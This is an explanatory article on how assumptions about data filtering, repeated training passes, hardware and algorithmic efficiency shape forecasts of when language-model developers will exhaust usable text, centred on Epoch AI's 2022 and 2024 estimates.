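# How far assumed efficiency gains drive estimates of available training data and compute

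## What do these forecasts count, and where does efficiency enter?

Forecasts of AI training resources estimate how much data and computing power developers will be able to put into a single AI model by some future date. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Forecasters try to predict when developers might run short of human writing worth training on, or of the chips, electricity and money that larger training runs require. Their estimates of the largest dataset or training run possible by a given date differ widely, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about efficiency. Forecasters must decide how much of the web is worth training on, how many times a model can usefully train on the same text, how much computation a dollar or a watt provides, and how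 quickly researchers will find ways to get the same results with fewer resources.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, used to train a model.

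A simple approximation ties the three quantities together:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. This count omits the operations that relate each token to the others in the same passage, which added little for the models and passage lengths that Kaplan and colleagues studied. D counts a token every time it is processed, so training on the same book twice doubles the computation but requires only one book's worth of data.

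With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, did better on nearly every task they measured.

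Put the two rules together and the parameters drop out. If N = D/20, then

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.3 × (1.4 × 10¹²)², or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the compute it actually used. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a forecaster who doubles the estimated supply of text quadruples the estimated size of the largest run it can support. The formula can also be used to estimate data from compute. Developers had not disclosed the datasets of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but outside estimates put their training compute near 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from which Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens. They also matched a future stock of 400 trillion usable tokens to a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

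The rule that compute grows as the square of the data is an empirical fit, and an earlier fit was quite different. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best dataset size grows only as the 0.27th power of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about three and a half times the text. If so, ten times the data would support some 5,000 times the compute, and hardly anyone would worry about running out. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to a training schedule that Kaplan and colleagues had held fixed for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could perform. Their own three methods of fitting gave powers between 0.50 and 0.54; at 0.54, ten times the data supports about 70 times the compute. The two groups also counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left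 out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the position of words, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The square rule is better supported, but a forecast of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP applies it almost five orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. Every run used to fit the rule also made less than one full pass through its data, so the fit includes no models trained on repeated text.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only prediction error for a fixed training budget, and that developers often go far above it to get a small model that is cheap to run. At k tokens per parameter, the formula becomes C = 6D²/k, so the same text supports only a fifth as much compute at 100 tokens per parameter as at 20.

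### Raw and effective quantities

Both text and compute come in a raw and an effective version, and forecasts that look contradictory sometimes just report different ones.

The raw stock of text is everything of a given kind that exists. The effective stock is what remains after a developer filters out low-quality text, multiplied by the gain from training on the rest more than once. If the raw stock is 500 trillion tokens, a fifth of it is worth keeping, and repeated passes make each kept token worth three, the effective stock is 500 × 0.2 × 3 = 300 trillion tokens, about what Epoch AI estimated in 2024. There is no standard measure of text quality, so the share worth keeping is an estimate based on a few filtering experiments. Assuming two fifths instead of one fifth doubles the effective stock, even though the raw stock is unchanged.

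Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defines it as the compute a developer would need to reach today's results by scaling up an earlier year's methods. The paper multiplies a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers. This gives a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute, although the number of operations performed grew only 300,000-fold. Two forecasters who agree on the supply of chips and power can therefore publish ceilings that differ by orders of magnitude if one reports training compute and the other reports effective compute.

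The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion at every scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts this in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), because some methods save much more in large runs than in small ones.

### Three places where efficiency enters

Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP a developer gets per watt or per dollar of equipment. Any ceiling on compute depends on it, because the physical limits are measured in other units. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) considered limits from electrical power and chip manufacturing, among others. Converting a power limit into a limit on FLOP requires an assumption about how many operations hardware will perform per watt in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since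 2023.

Data efficiency covers filtering, training on the same data more than once, and any other method that gets more from each token. Forecasts can include it on the supply side, as a larger effective stock of data, or on the demand side, as a smaller dataset needed for the same result.

Training methods change how much compute a given ability takes. Researchers call the yearly fall algorithmic progress, a slightly misleading name, since better data accounts for some of it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, described it as growth in two imaginary quantities, effective parameters and effective data: with better methods, a model performs as if it had more of each. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates add:

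growth in effective compute = growth in effective parameters + growth in effective data

Some efficiency gains bring the exhaustion of text closer, and others postpone it. Cheaper hardware brings it closer because a developer with a constant budget gets 1.49 times the FLOP each year and, under the 20-to-one rule, will want about 1.22 (√1.49) times the tokens. Better use of data postpones it. Better training methods may do either, depending on how much of the gain comes from better use of data and on what developers do with the gain.

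### One-off multipliers and yearly rates

Some efficiency gains happen once, while others compound. A better filter might double the usable share of the web, but it cannot double it every year. The two kinds of gain therefore have very different effects on a forecast date.

Let demand for tokens grow by a factor g each year, from D₀ today, against a fixed effective stock S. Text runs out after

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln(g)

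years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiply the stock by m and the date moves back by ln(m)/ln(g). From some 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The compute trend points to nearly the same number: Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and the square root of five is 2.24. With g at 2.4, a stock five times as large buys ln(5)/ln(2.4), or about 1.8 years.

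That is not much for a fivefold error. Villalobos and colleagues met the same effect when they considered adding the private text on social networks and messaging services. By their estimate this could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, about three times their upper estimate for the indexed web, and it would delay the bottleneck by only a year and a half. (The formula gives 1.3 years for a tripling. Their projected demand slows down after about 2030, which lengthens any delay.)

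A sustained rate works on the denominator. If the text needed for a given result falls by a factor e each year, demand grows by g/e instead of g, and

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln(g/e)

If 15 trillion tokens are in use today, 300 trillion are available, and demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the supply runs out in about 3.4 years with no efficiency gain. It lasts about 6.4 years if efficiency gains cut data needs 1.5-fold a year, and about 16 years if they halve them each year. Both rates of gain are illustrative, and nobody has measured either directly. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth in demand, using the two ends of the 95% interval that Villalobos and colleagues gave for the 2.4-fold rate.

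| Assumption about efficiency | Demand grows 1.86-fold a year | Demand grows 2.4-fold a year | Demand grows 3.02-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 4.8 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Stock five times larger, once | 7.4 years | 5.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Data needs fall 1.5-fold a year | 13.9 years | 6.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Data needs halve each year | never | 16.4 years | 7.3 years |

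Uncertainty about demand moves the date when text runs out by about two years if there is no yearly efficiency gain, but if data needs halve each year, the date could be anywhere from seven years away to never. The result becomes very sensitive to the yearly gain e as it approaches demand growth g. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the text lasts 16 years with a yearly gain of 2.0, 34 years with a gain of 2.2, and indefinitely with a gain of 2.4. A one-off multiplier also matters more when net demand grows slowly. The fivefold larger stock adds 1.8 years with no yearly gain, but almost nine if data needs also halve each year.

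The projected date of text exhaustion depends heavily on how fast data efficiency improves, which is hard to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues, citing Ho and colleagues, wrote that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), and suggested that the part due to data efficiency might be fast enough to make up for the exhaustion of text. If the gain is split evenly between parameters and data, data needs fall about 1.6-fold a year, which postpones exhaustion by a few years. If it all came through data, needs would fall slightly faster than demand rises. Ho has since written that the decomposition in the 2024 study attributed most of the gain to data, but that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. He calls the decomposition pretty weak evidence.

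### Do developers keep the saving?

The longer delays in the table occur only if developers use efficiency gains to train on less text, for example by using half the text when a method reaches the same target with half. They could instead use all the text they had planned to use and get a better model. Token use would then still grow 2.4-fold a year and exhaust the stock in 3.4 years, however good the methods become, but the models would be more capable by that date. In an intermediate case, where text needs could halve each year but developers use only enough of the gain to reduce text use by a factor of 1.41 a year, exhaustion takes 5.7 years.

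For compute, at least, developers have mostly put the savings from efficiency gains into more compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that efficiency gains cause companies to "spend more, not less" on training, because a smarter model is worth so much that they put every saving into building one. This argument suited his case for restricting chip sales to China, but it is also consistent with the record. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* (2025) notes that spending on AI compute rose by over three orders of magnitude while the cost of any given ability was falling fast. It gives two reasons: better methods raise the return on a very large run, and people find new uses for cheaper AI services, particularly where they can replace human labour.

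According to the same essay, developers would start to keep the savings from efficiency gains if demand for AI became saturated. People don't necessarily use more of something when they learn to use it more efficiently. More economical cars, for example, have tended to cut fuel bills without much extra driving. Spending on computers grew as a share of the American economy until about 2000 and then fell, plausibly because most people who wanted a computer had one.

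A developer can buy more chips, but can't buy more text once one training run has used all the usable text. After that, data efficiency becomes a way to improve the next model with the same text. Using the savings from efficiency early therefore makes text run out sooner, but doesn't make running out a greater barrier.

The 2.4-fold growth in datasets comes from years in which training methods were already improving quickly, so the trend already includes any savings developers kept. Dividing 2.4 by the historical rate of improvement would count those savings twice. A lower figure is justified only if data efficiency starts improving faster or developers change what they do with the gains.

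### Counting a gain twice

A related mistake is to count one gain twice, as both more supply and less demand. Suppose a new technique makes every token worth two. A forecaster may raise the stock from 300 trillion to 600 trillion, or lower present use from 15 trillion to 7.5 trillion. Either way, the stock is 40 times present use and exhaustion takes 4.2 years. Making both changes gives a ratio of 80 and a date 0.8 years too late. That error is tolerable for a one-time gain, but not for a gain that repeats every year. If data needs halve each year and the forecaster also doubles the effective stock each year for the same improvement, the forecast changes from exhaustion in 16 years to no exhaustion at all.

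Rereading and filtering can both be counted twice. Extra passes over the same text enlarge the effective stock and also reduce the amount of distinct text a developer must collect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell better data from better use of data, so their measured efficiency gains include some unknown contribution from cleaner text. A forecaster who enlarges the stock because better filters will make more of the web usable, and then applies the full measured rate of efficiency gains to demand, counts the benefit of filtering twice.

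Effective compute carries the same risk of double counting, because it already includes gains in data efficiency. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The best later model needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass. Someone who multiplied compute by 44, and then by another 22 for learning from less data, would count the 22-fold gain twice and claim a 968-fold improvement.

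## Why did one group's estimate of usable text grow almost thirtyfold in two years?

In November 2022, six researchers led by Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI estimated that about 9 trillion words (roughly 11 trillion tokens) of high-quality text existed for training language models, and they expected developers to use all of it before 2026. In June 2024, the same six put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to 2028. The estimate grew because they now believed that ordinary web pages, once filtered, could replace books and papers in training, and because they had begun to count repeated passes over the same text, not because they had found much more of it.

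### Books, papers and code

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) built on a calculation by the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist, who argued in *Chinchilla's wild implications* that training data would soon hold back language models. The paper added probability distributions for supply and demand, so that each forecast date came with a range. It counted high-quality and low-quality text separately. High-quality text was the kind developers already put in their training datasets, such as books, scientific papers, code and carefully selected web pages. Low-quality text covered nearly everything people had written online.

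Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text from the parts they could count. They put public code at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words, scientific papers at 0.6 to 1 trillion (up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words each) and digital books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion. These sources supplied 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in the training datasets of the time, so the researchers divided their total by that share. As a rough check, the geometric midpoints of the three ranges add up to about 3 trillion words, and dividing by 0.4 gives 7.5 trillion. Their full simulation gave 9 trillion, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

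The scaling step added selected web pages to the total only in proportion to the supply of books, papers and code, so the estimate would have been the same even if the web had contained ten times as many good pages.

The high-quality stock was only 4.5 times as large as the largest training dataset in 2022, which had about 2 trillion words. If datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate the group measured later, the largest would match the stock in about 1.7 years, around the middle of 2024. The published medians were almost the same, at 2024.5 from extrapolating past dataset growth and 2024.1 from projecting compute growth and calculating the matching dataset size. The 90% intervals ended in 2025, which is why the group forecast exhaustion before 2026.

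The low-quality stock was far larger. The researchers assumed that the indexed web alone, meaning the pages that search engines list, held 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words. They expected the low-quality stock to run out between 2030 and 2050, with median dates of 2032 under the dataset trend and 2040 under the compute projection.

The 2022 paper assumed that trends in data use and production would continue without major gains in data efficiency, and it called that assumption unrealistic. Its model left out synthetic data and the economic response to scarcity, and the paper warned that the historical trend came from a decade of abnormally fast growth in compute. It also mentioned that developers might learn to extract high-quality text from low-quality sources, which is close to what the 2024 revision assumes. For these reasons, it gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would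 significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on a poll of Epoch AI staff.

### The 2024 estimate, step by step

For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues started with the whole indexed web and narrowed it down. They estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 200 million results for it, the index holds about 200 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

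They took the amount of text on a page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets. An average page held about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying through gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median for the raw stock is 510 trillion tokens. It is higher than the simple product, probably because the researchers drew each input from a range, and the ranges for pages and for bytes per token (2 to 5) both extend further toward values that give more tokens. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that width comes from uncertainty in the page count.

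*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing methods of building training datasets, provides a separate check on the text per page. Its researchers extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023 and got 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents. That is 1,200 tokens a document, compared with about 1,750 in the calculation above. At 1,200 tokens a page, Google's index would hold 300 trillion tokens. The lower count per page may partly reflect a different method of separating text from the rest of the page. The 240 trillion tokens also include a lot of repetition, since Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues counted only 75 billion distinct addresses in Common Crawl and put its text at 130 trillion tokens.

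They then made two adjustments to get from the raw stock to the effective stock. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without a significant loss of performance. For repeated passes, they multiplied by 3 to 5. Experiments on repeated training had put the largest possible gain at 3 to 15 times, and they cut the top of that range because reaching it would take a very inefficient number of passes. With a fifth of the text kept and the lower reuse figure,

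510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

which is the headline estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The midpoint of the reuse range is nearer 3.9, and that gives 395 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues use about 400 trillion for the stock at the time when demand catches up with it. Growth of the web could account for much of the difference too, because 300 trillion tokens growing at 5% a year become 365 trillion in four years.

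The researchers guessed that the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year. By the same counting method, Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep writing new pages. Dead links may explain this, since estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. The choice of growth rate matters little, because ten years of growth at 20% instead of 10% would leave a stock about 2.4 times as large, and demand grows by that much in one year.

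They also estimated the total from how much text people upload. They used statistics on large platforms' users to estimate that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then scaled this figure for past years by the number of internet users and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web, and the estimate of 510 trillion is well below it.

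### When demand catches up

The 2024 version again projects demand for data in two ways. The first starts from the largest datasets of the time, which the researchers put at around 10 trillion tokens, and extends the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, datasets pass 1,000 trillion tokens in 2029. The second forecasts training compute and derives dataset size from it with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, because growth in compute drove the historical trend and can't continue at the same pace forever.

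Villalobos and colleagues combined the two into one distribution, which gives a median year of 2028 for full use of the stock and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They match the median to a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which needs the full 400 trillion tokens. With the headline stock of 300 trillion, the square rule gives only 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the study's two best-known numbers are not quite consistent. All these dates assume compute-optimal training, and developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the stock sooner.

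Progress could continue for a while after developers had used the whole stock, because they could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and go on adding parameters. The researchers calculate that this could bring gains equal to those from up to two further orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but it would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Progress would slow for three to six years and then level off.

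### Where the thirtyfold comes from

With the 2022 estimate converted from words to tokens, the growth breaks down as follows.

| Step | Stock (trillion tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text, 2022 | 11 | |
| A fifth of the indexed web | 102 | 9-fold |
| Same text with reuse | 306 to 395 | 3- to 4-fold |

Counting filtered web text accounts for about two thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant scale for estimating when text will run out. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the ninefold increase from counting this text delays exhaustion by 2.5 years, and the remaining threefold increase delays it by another 1.3 years. The entire revision therefore postponed the estimated date of exhaustion by about four years.

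Villalobos and colleagues give the same two causes for the change but smaller factors. They start from about 10 trillion tokens and attribute a fivefold increase to filtered web text and a further two- to fivefold increase to repeated passes. Multiplying these gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion tokens, which is below their own estimate of 300 trillion. The ninefold figure fits their published inputs better.

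Part of the ninefold increase may come from counting more languages rather than from a change in quality standards. In 2022 the group described its stock as English-language text, while the 2024 estimate covers pages in every language. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, though other surveys of the web put the share between 20% and 59%. At 45%, the filtered English text comes to 46 trillion tokens. The ninefold increase is then the product of about a fourfold increase from accepting more web text and a 2.2-fold increase from including other languages.

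Change in the estimated raw supply explains little of the growth. The 2024 estimate for the indexed web, 510 trillion tokens, is about 400 trillion words, well within the range of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words that the group had assumed in 2022. At that time, the group classed most of those pages as low-quality text, which it expected to last beyond 2030. In 2024 it reclassified a fifth of them as usable. This fits with the new exhaustion date of 2028, which falls between the earlier dates for high-quality and low-quality text.

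### Can filtered web pages replace books?

The main evidence for the promotion came from the team behind Falcon, a family of language models from Abu Dhabi. Until then, most developers had thought that a good model needed some curated text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested this by building a dataset from Common Crawl alone. They blocked fraudulent and adult sites, extracted the main text of each page and kept the English pages. They then used simple rules to remove pages full of repetition, lists of keywords or strings of symbols, along with stray lines such as navigation buttons. Finally, they deleted near-identical pages and any run of more than 50 tokens that occurred elsewhere. They also left out Wikipedia and other common curated sources, so that curated text couldn't explain any good results.

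They compared RefinedWeb with unfiltered English web text and with The Pile, a popular curated collection in which web pages make up only 18% of the text. They trained identical models on each dataset and averaged their accuracy over six language tasks. With 1 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%, compared with 53.4% for The Pile and 52.7% for the unfiltered text. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 59.8%, 57.9% and 57.4%, in the same order. Models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models at equal compute.

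The experiment supports the claim that careful processing can make up for the lack of curated sources, at least in small models and on short English tasks. It is weaker support for the 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, because the longest runs used 350 billion tokens and the estimate depends on 100 trillion tokens of web text being good enough. They also cite a 2023 study of The Pile in which raising the share of web text to between 40% and 70% substantially improved results, but that mixture still contained a lot of curated text.

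Newer work points the same way. Many developers now train a classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality documents from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the high-quality set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that a model trained on the selected pages can outperform one trained on the high-quality set itself, even when that set is large enough to train on. The paper attributes this to the classifier implicitly filtering the high-quality set as well, which has weak parts of its own. If this holds for large models, it was a mistake in 2022 to tie the stock to the supply of books and papers, and the remaining question is how much of the web to keep.

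### How much survives the filter?

The range of 10% to 40% is based on two experiments, but the numbers Villalobos and colleagues took from them don't match those in the original papers.

The group used the RefinedWeb paper as its source for a reduction of around 30% due to filtering. In that paper, Penedo and colleagues report that filtering removed 51% of the extracted English text, and that filtering and deduplication together removed 75%.

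The other experiment came from the AI company Cohere. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranked passages from a Common Crawl snapshot by perplexity, which measures how poorly an existing language model predicts a text, and trained new models on different slices of the ranking. The best slice was the middle half, which left out the most and least predictable passages. A model trained on it predicted unseen text 0.97% better than a model trained on everything. Training on the middle 30% gave a gain of 0.80%.

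Villalobos and colleagues get the low end of their range, 10%, by treating a random sample as a quality filter. They say that Marion and colleagues first used ordinary rules to cut the crawl to 20% of its size, then halved it by perplexity ranking. But Marion and colleagues chose that 20% at random to save compute, because every slice required training a new model. They also filtered with rules, but they don't give 20% as the share that passed.

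The error removes support only for the low end of the assumed range, 10%. If rules like RefinedWeb's keep 49% of the text and the perplexity ranking then keeps half of that, about 25% is left, which is near the middle of the range.

The Cohere experiment already relied on repeated text. Its smaller models, with 124 million parameters, processed 33 billion tokens whichever part of the dataset they trained on. That meant 4.4 passes through the full dataset, but almost 9 through the middle half and more than 14 through the middle 30%. So the result shows that half of the text is enough if a model trains on it twice as many times. The 2024 estimate assumes half of the text is good, then multiplies that half by 3 to 5 to account for repetition, which may count some of the same benefit twice.

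Duplicates are another reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. The range of 10% to 40% applies to deduplicated text, but the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens is based on a count of distinct pages, and different pages can contain the same text. In RefinedWeb, deduplication removed half of the text that remained after filtering. Some of those duplicates came from repeat visits to the same address, which a count of distinct pages already excludes, so correcting for duplicates should lower the estimate by somewhere between nothing and half.

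One can also bypass the percentages and scale up from the finished dataset. Penedo and colleagues obtained 5 trillion tokens of clean English text from Common Crawl. The indexed web holds about 3.9 times as much text as Common Crawl by the 2024 estimates, and English is about 45% of the pages. If the rest of the web resembles the part they processed,

5 trillion × 3.9 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 44 trillion tokens

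of clean, distinct text exist in all languages. That is less than half of the 102 trillion in the 2024 estimate. With reuse it becomes 130 trillion to 170 trillion, still inside the published interval but near the bottom.

### The best filter depends on the size of the run

Later datasets have used much stricter filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much raw Common Crawl text remains after each of several well-known pipelines. Keeping only English leaves 28% of the tokens. A reproduction of the RefinedWeb rules leaves 13%, or 46% of the English text, close to the original figure of 49%. The pipeline for DCLM-Baseline, the DataComp-LM project's dataset, leaves 2.1%. It adds deduplication and a classifier that favours pages resembling clear explanations and answers to instructions.

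Applying that 2.1% to the indexed web leaves 11 trillion tokens, the same as the 2022 estimate. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the quality standard. A developer who wanted only English text of DCLM-Baseline quality, and trained on it only once, would have no more text from the whole indexed web than the researchers estimated in 2022. Including other languages and keeping the best 7% of the text in each would raise the total to 38 trillion.

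Filtering doesn't have to be so strict, however. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out that filters which discard 90% of the data leave too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They built a looser pipeline at the chip company NVIDIA, which combined several classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules and used a model to rephrase some of the text. Their dataset had four times as many distinct human-written tokens as DCLM-Baseline, and models trained on each scored equally well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

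Researchers at Apple found that the best share to keep rises steadily with compute. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the ranking. The top 3% was best for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, the top 10% at around 10²² and the top 30% at 10²³. They fitted the trend with

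share to keep (in per cent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest current training runs. Nobody should read that as advice to stop filtering. The pages had already passed a light filter before the ranking, the experiments stopped far below that scale, and the researchers note that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text. The direction is clear all the same, and it held even though their models never saw the same page twice.

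Mohri and colleagues asked when unfiltered Common Crawl becomes the best choice. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models on each sample and on its filtered versions, for as many passes as helped. On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text started out worst, but with enough training it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. In most comparisons, small models never did better on the unfiltered text. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can process bad text in separate components, without disturbing what it has learned from good text. Adding pages with the words in random order also improved models that had enough parameters and training.

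The larger the sample, the more compute unfiltered text needed to outperform filtered text. Extending this trend to all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool puts the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, based on a comparison with the RefinedWeb rules only. That is 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect text to run out, so on this estimate some filtering would still help in 2028. The extrapolation is very long, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

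The two estimates of when to stop filtering differ by a factor of more than 10,000, partly because one starts from pages that are already fairly clean and the other from raw text in all languages. But both imply that larger training runs can use a larger share of the web. The two experiments behind the 10% to 40% range used small models, so forecasts based on them will tend to underestimate the stock available to large ones. This underestimate could outweigh the overestimate from duplicates and double counting, since keeping everything would multiply the stock by five.

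### Private text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes text that search engines can't reach, mainly posts on closed social networks and private messages. Villalobos and colleagues also made a very rough estimate of this text. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which makes about 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all such platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives a total of 1,370 trillion when based on Twitter, 580 trillion when based on Instagram and 140 trillion when based on Reddit, a public site that they included as a check. They took the geometric mean of the four totals, 760 trillion, and expect it to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

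For messages, they started from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and estimated 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. They seem to have made a mistake in converting an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, since at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting this would raise the yearly figure to about 260 trillion but hardly affect any date.

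Adding 760 trillion tokens of posts and 1,000 trillion of messages to the median raw stock of 510 trillion makes it 4.5 times as large. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the larger stock would last 1.7 years longer, close to the paper's figure of a year and a half. This assumes that filtering removes no larger a share of private text than of web pages.

Social media posts and private messages probably wouldn't add much usable training text. The researchers expect social media posts to be substantially lower in quality than web pages, and they know little about how useful private messages would be. Training on private messages would also gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Competing companies hold the text, so no single developer could use all of it in one training run. A developer with access to Facebook's posts and comments alone would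 gain about 100 trillion raw tokens, enough for two or three months.

### Re-running the date

The table below repeats the 2024 forecast with one or two assumptions changed at a time. Demand starts at 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year, while the stock stays constant. The reuse factor is 3.9, the midpoint of the assumed range, except where there is no reuse. This calculation is cruder than the original simulation but reproduces its median year.

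| Assumptions | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|
| As published: 20% kept, with reuse | 395 | 2028.2 |
| No reuse | 102 | 2026.7 |
| 10% kept | 198 | 2027.4 |
| 10% kept, no reuse | 51 | 2025.9 |
| 7% kept, as strict as DCLM-Baseline | 147 | 2027.1 |
| Scaled up from RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens | 170 | 2027.2 |
| 40% kept | 790 | 2029.0 |
| Everything kept | 1,975 | 2030.0 |
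| Private text added, 20% kept | 1,760 | 2029.9 |

Assuming no reuse of text moves the projected date a year and a half earlier, about as much as including private text would delay it. Using the low end of the filter range moves it less than a year earlier. Together, the two changes bring the date to the end of 2025, the outer limit of the 2022 forecast. A forecaster could therefore accept the whole raw stock of 510 trillion tokens and still come close to the old date by filtering strictly for quality and allowing only one pass over the text.

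The row for keeping everything is the least certain because it applies the full reuse factor to raw web text, while the experiments behind that factor used cleaner data. Even this fivefold increase over the published stock adds less than two years.

Assumptions about demand can move the date when text runs out just as far. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which is above the 2.4-fold in the 2024 forecast and outside its 95% interval. At that rate, the published stock of 395 trillion tokens would run out in 2026.8, almost the same date as with slower growth and no reuse.

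## How many times can a model usefully train on the same text?

The 2024 forecast's multiplier of 3 to 5 for repeated passes comes from experiments published in 2023. Newer experiments have gained considerably more from repeated text, but only with datasets of a few billion tokens at most, and often using a great deal of compute.

### Four passes

Before 2023, developers usually trained large language models on each piece of text once. One exception was Galactica, a model for scientific text, which made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. Its developers stopped when its predictions of unseen text got slightly worse at the start of the fifth pass. They had no comparable model trained only on fresh text, so they couldn't tell how much the repetition had worsened its predictions.

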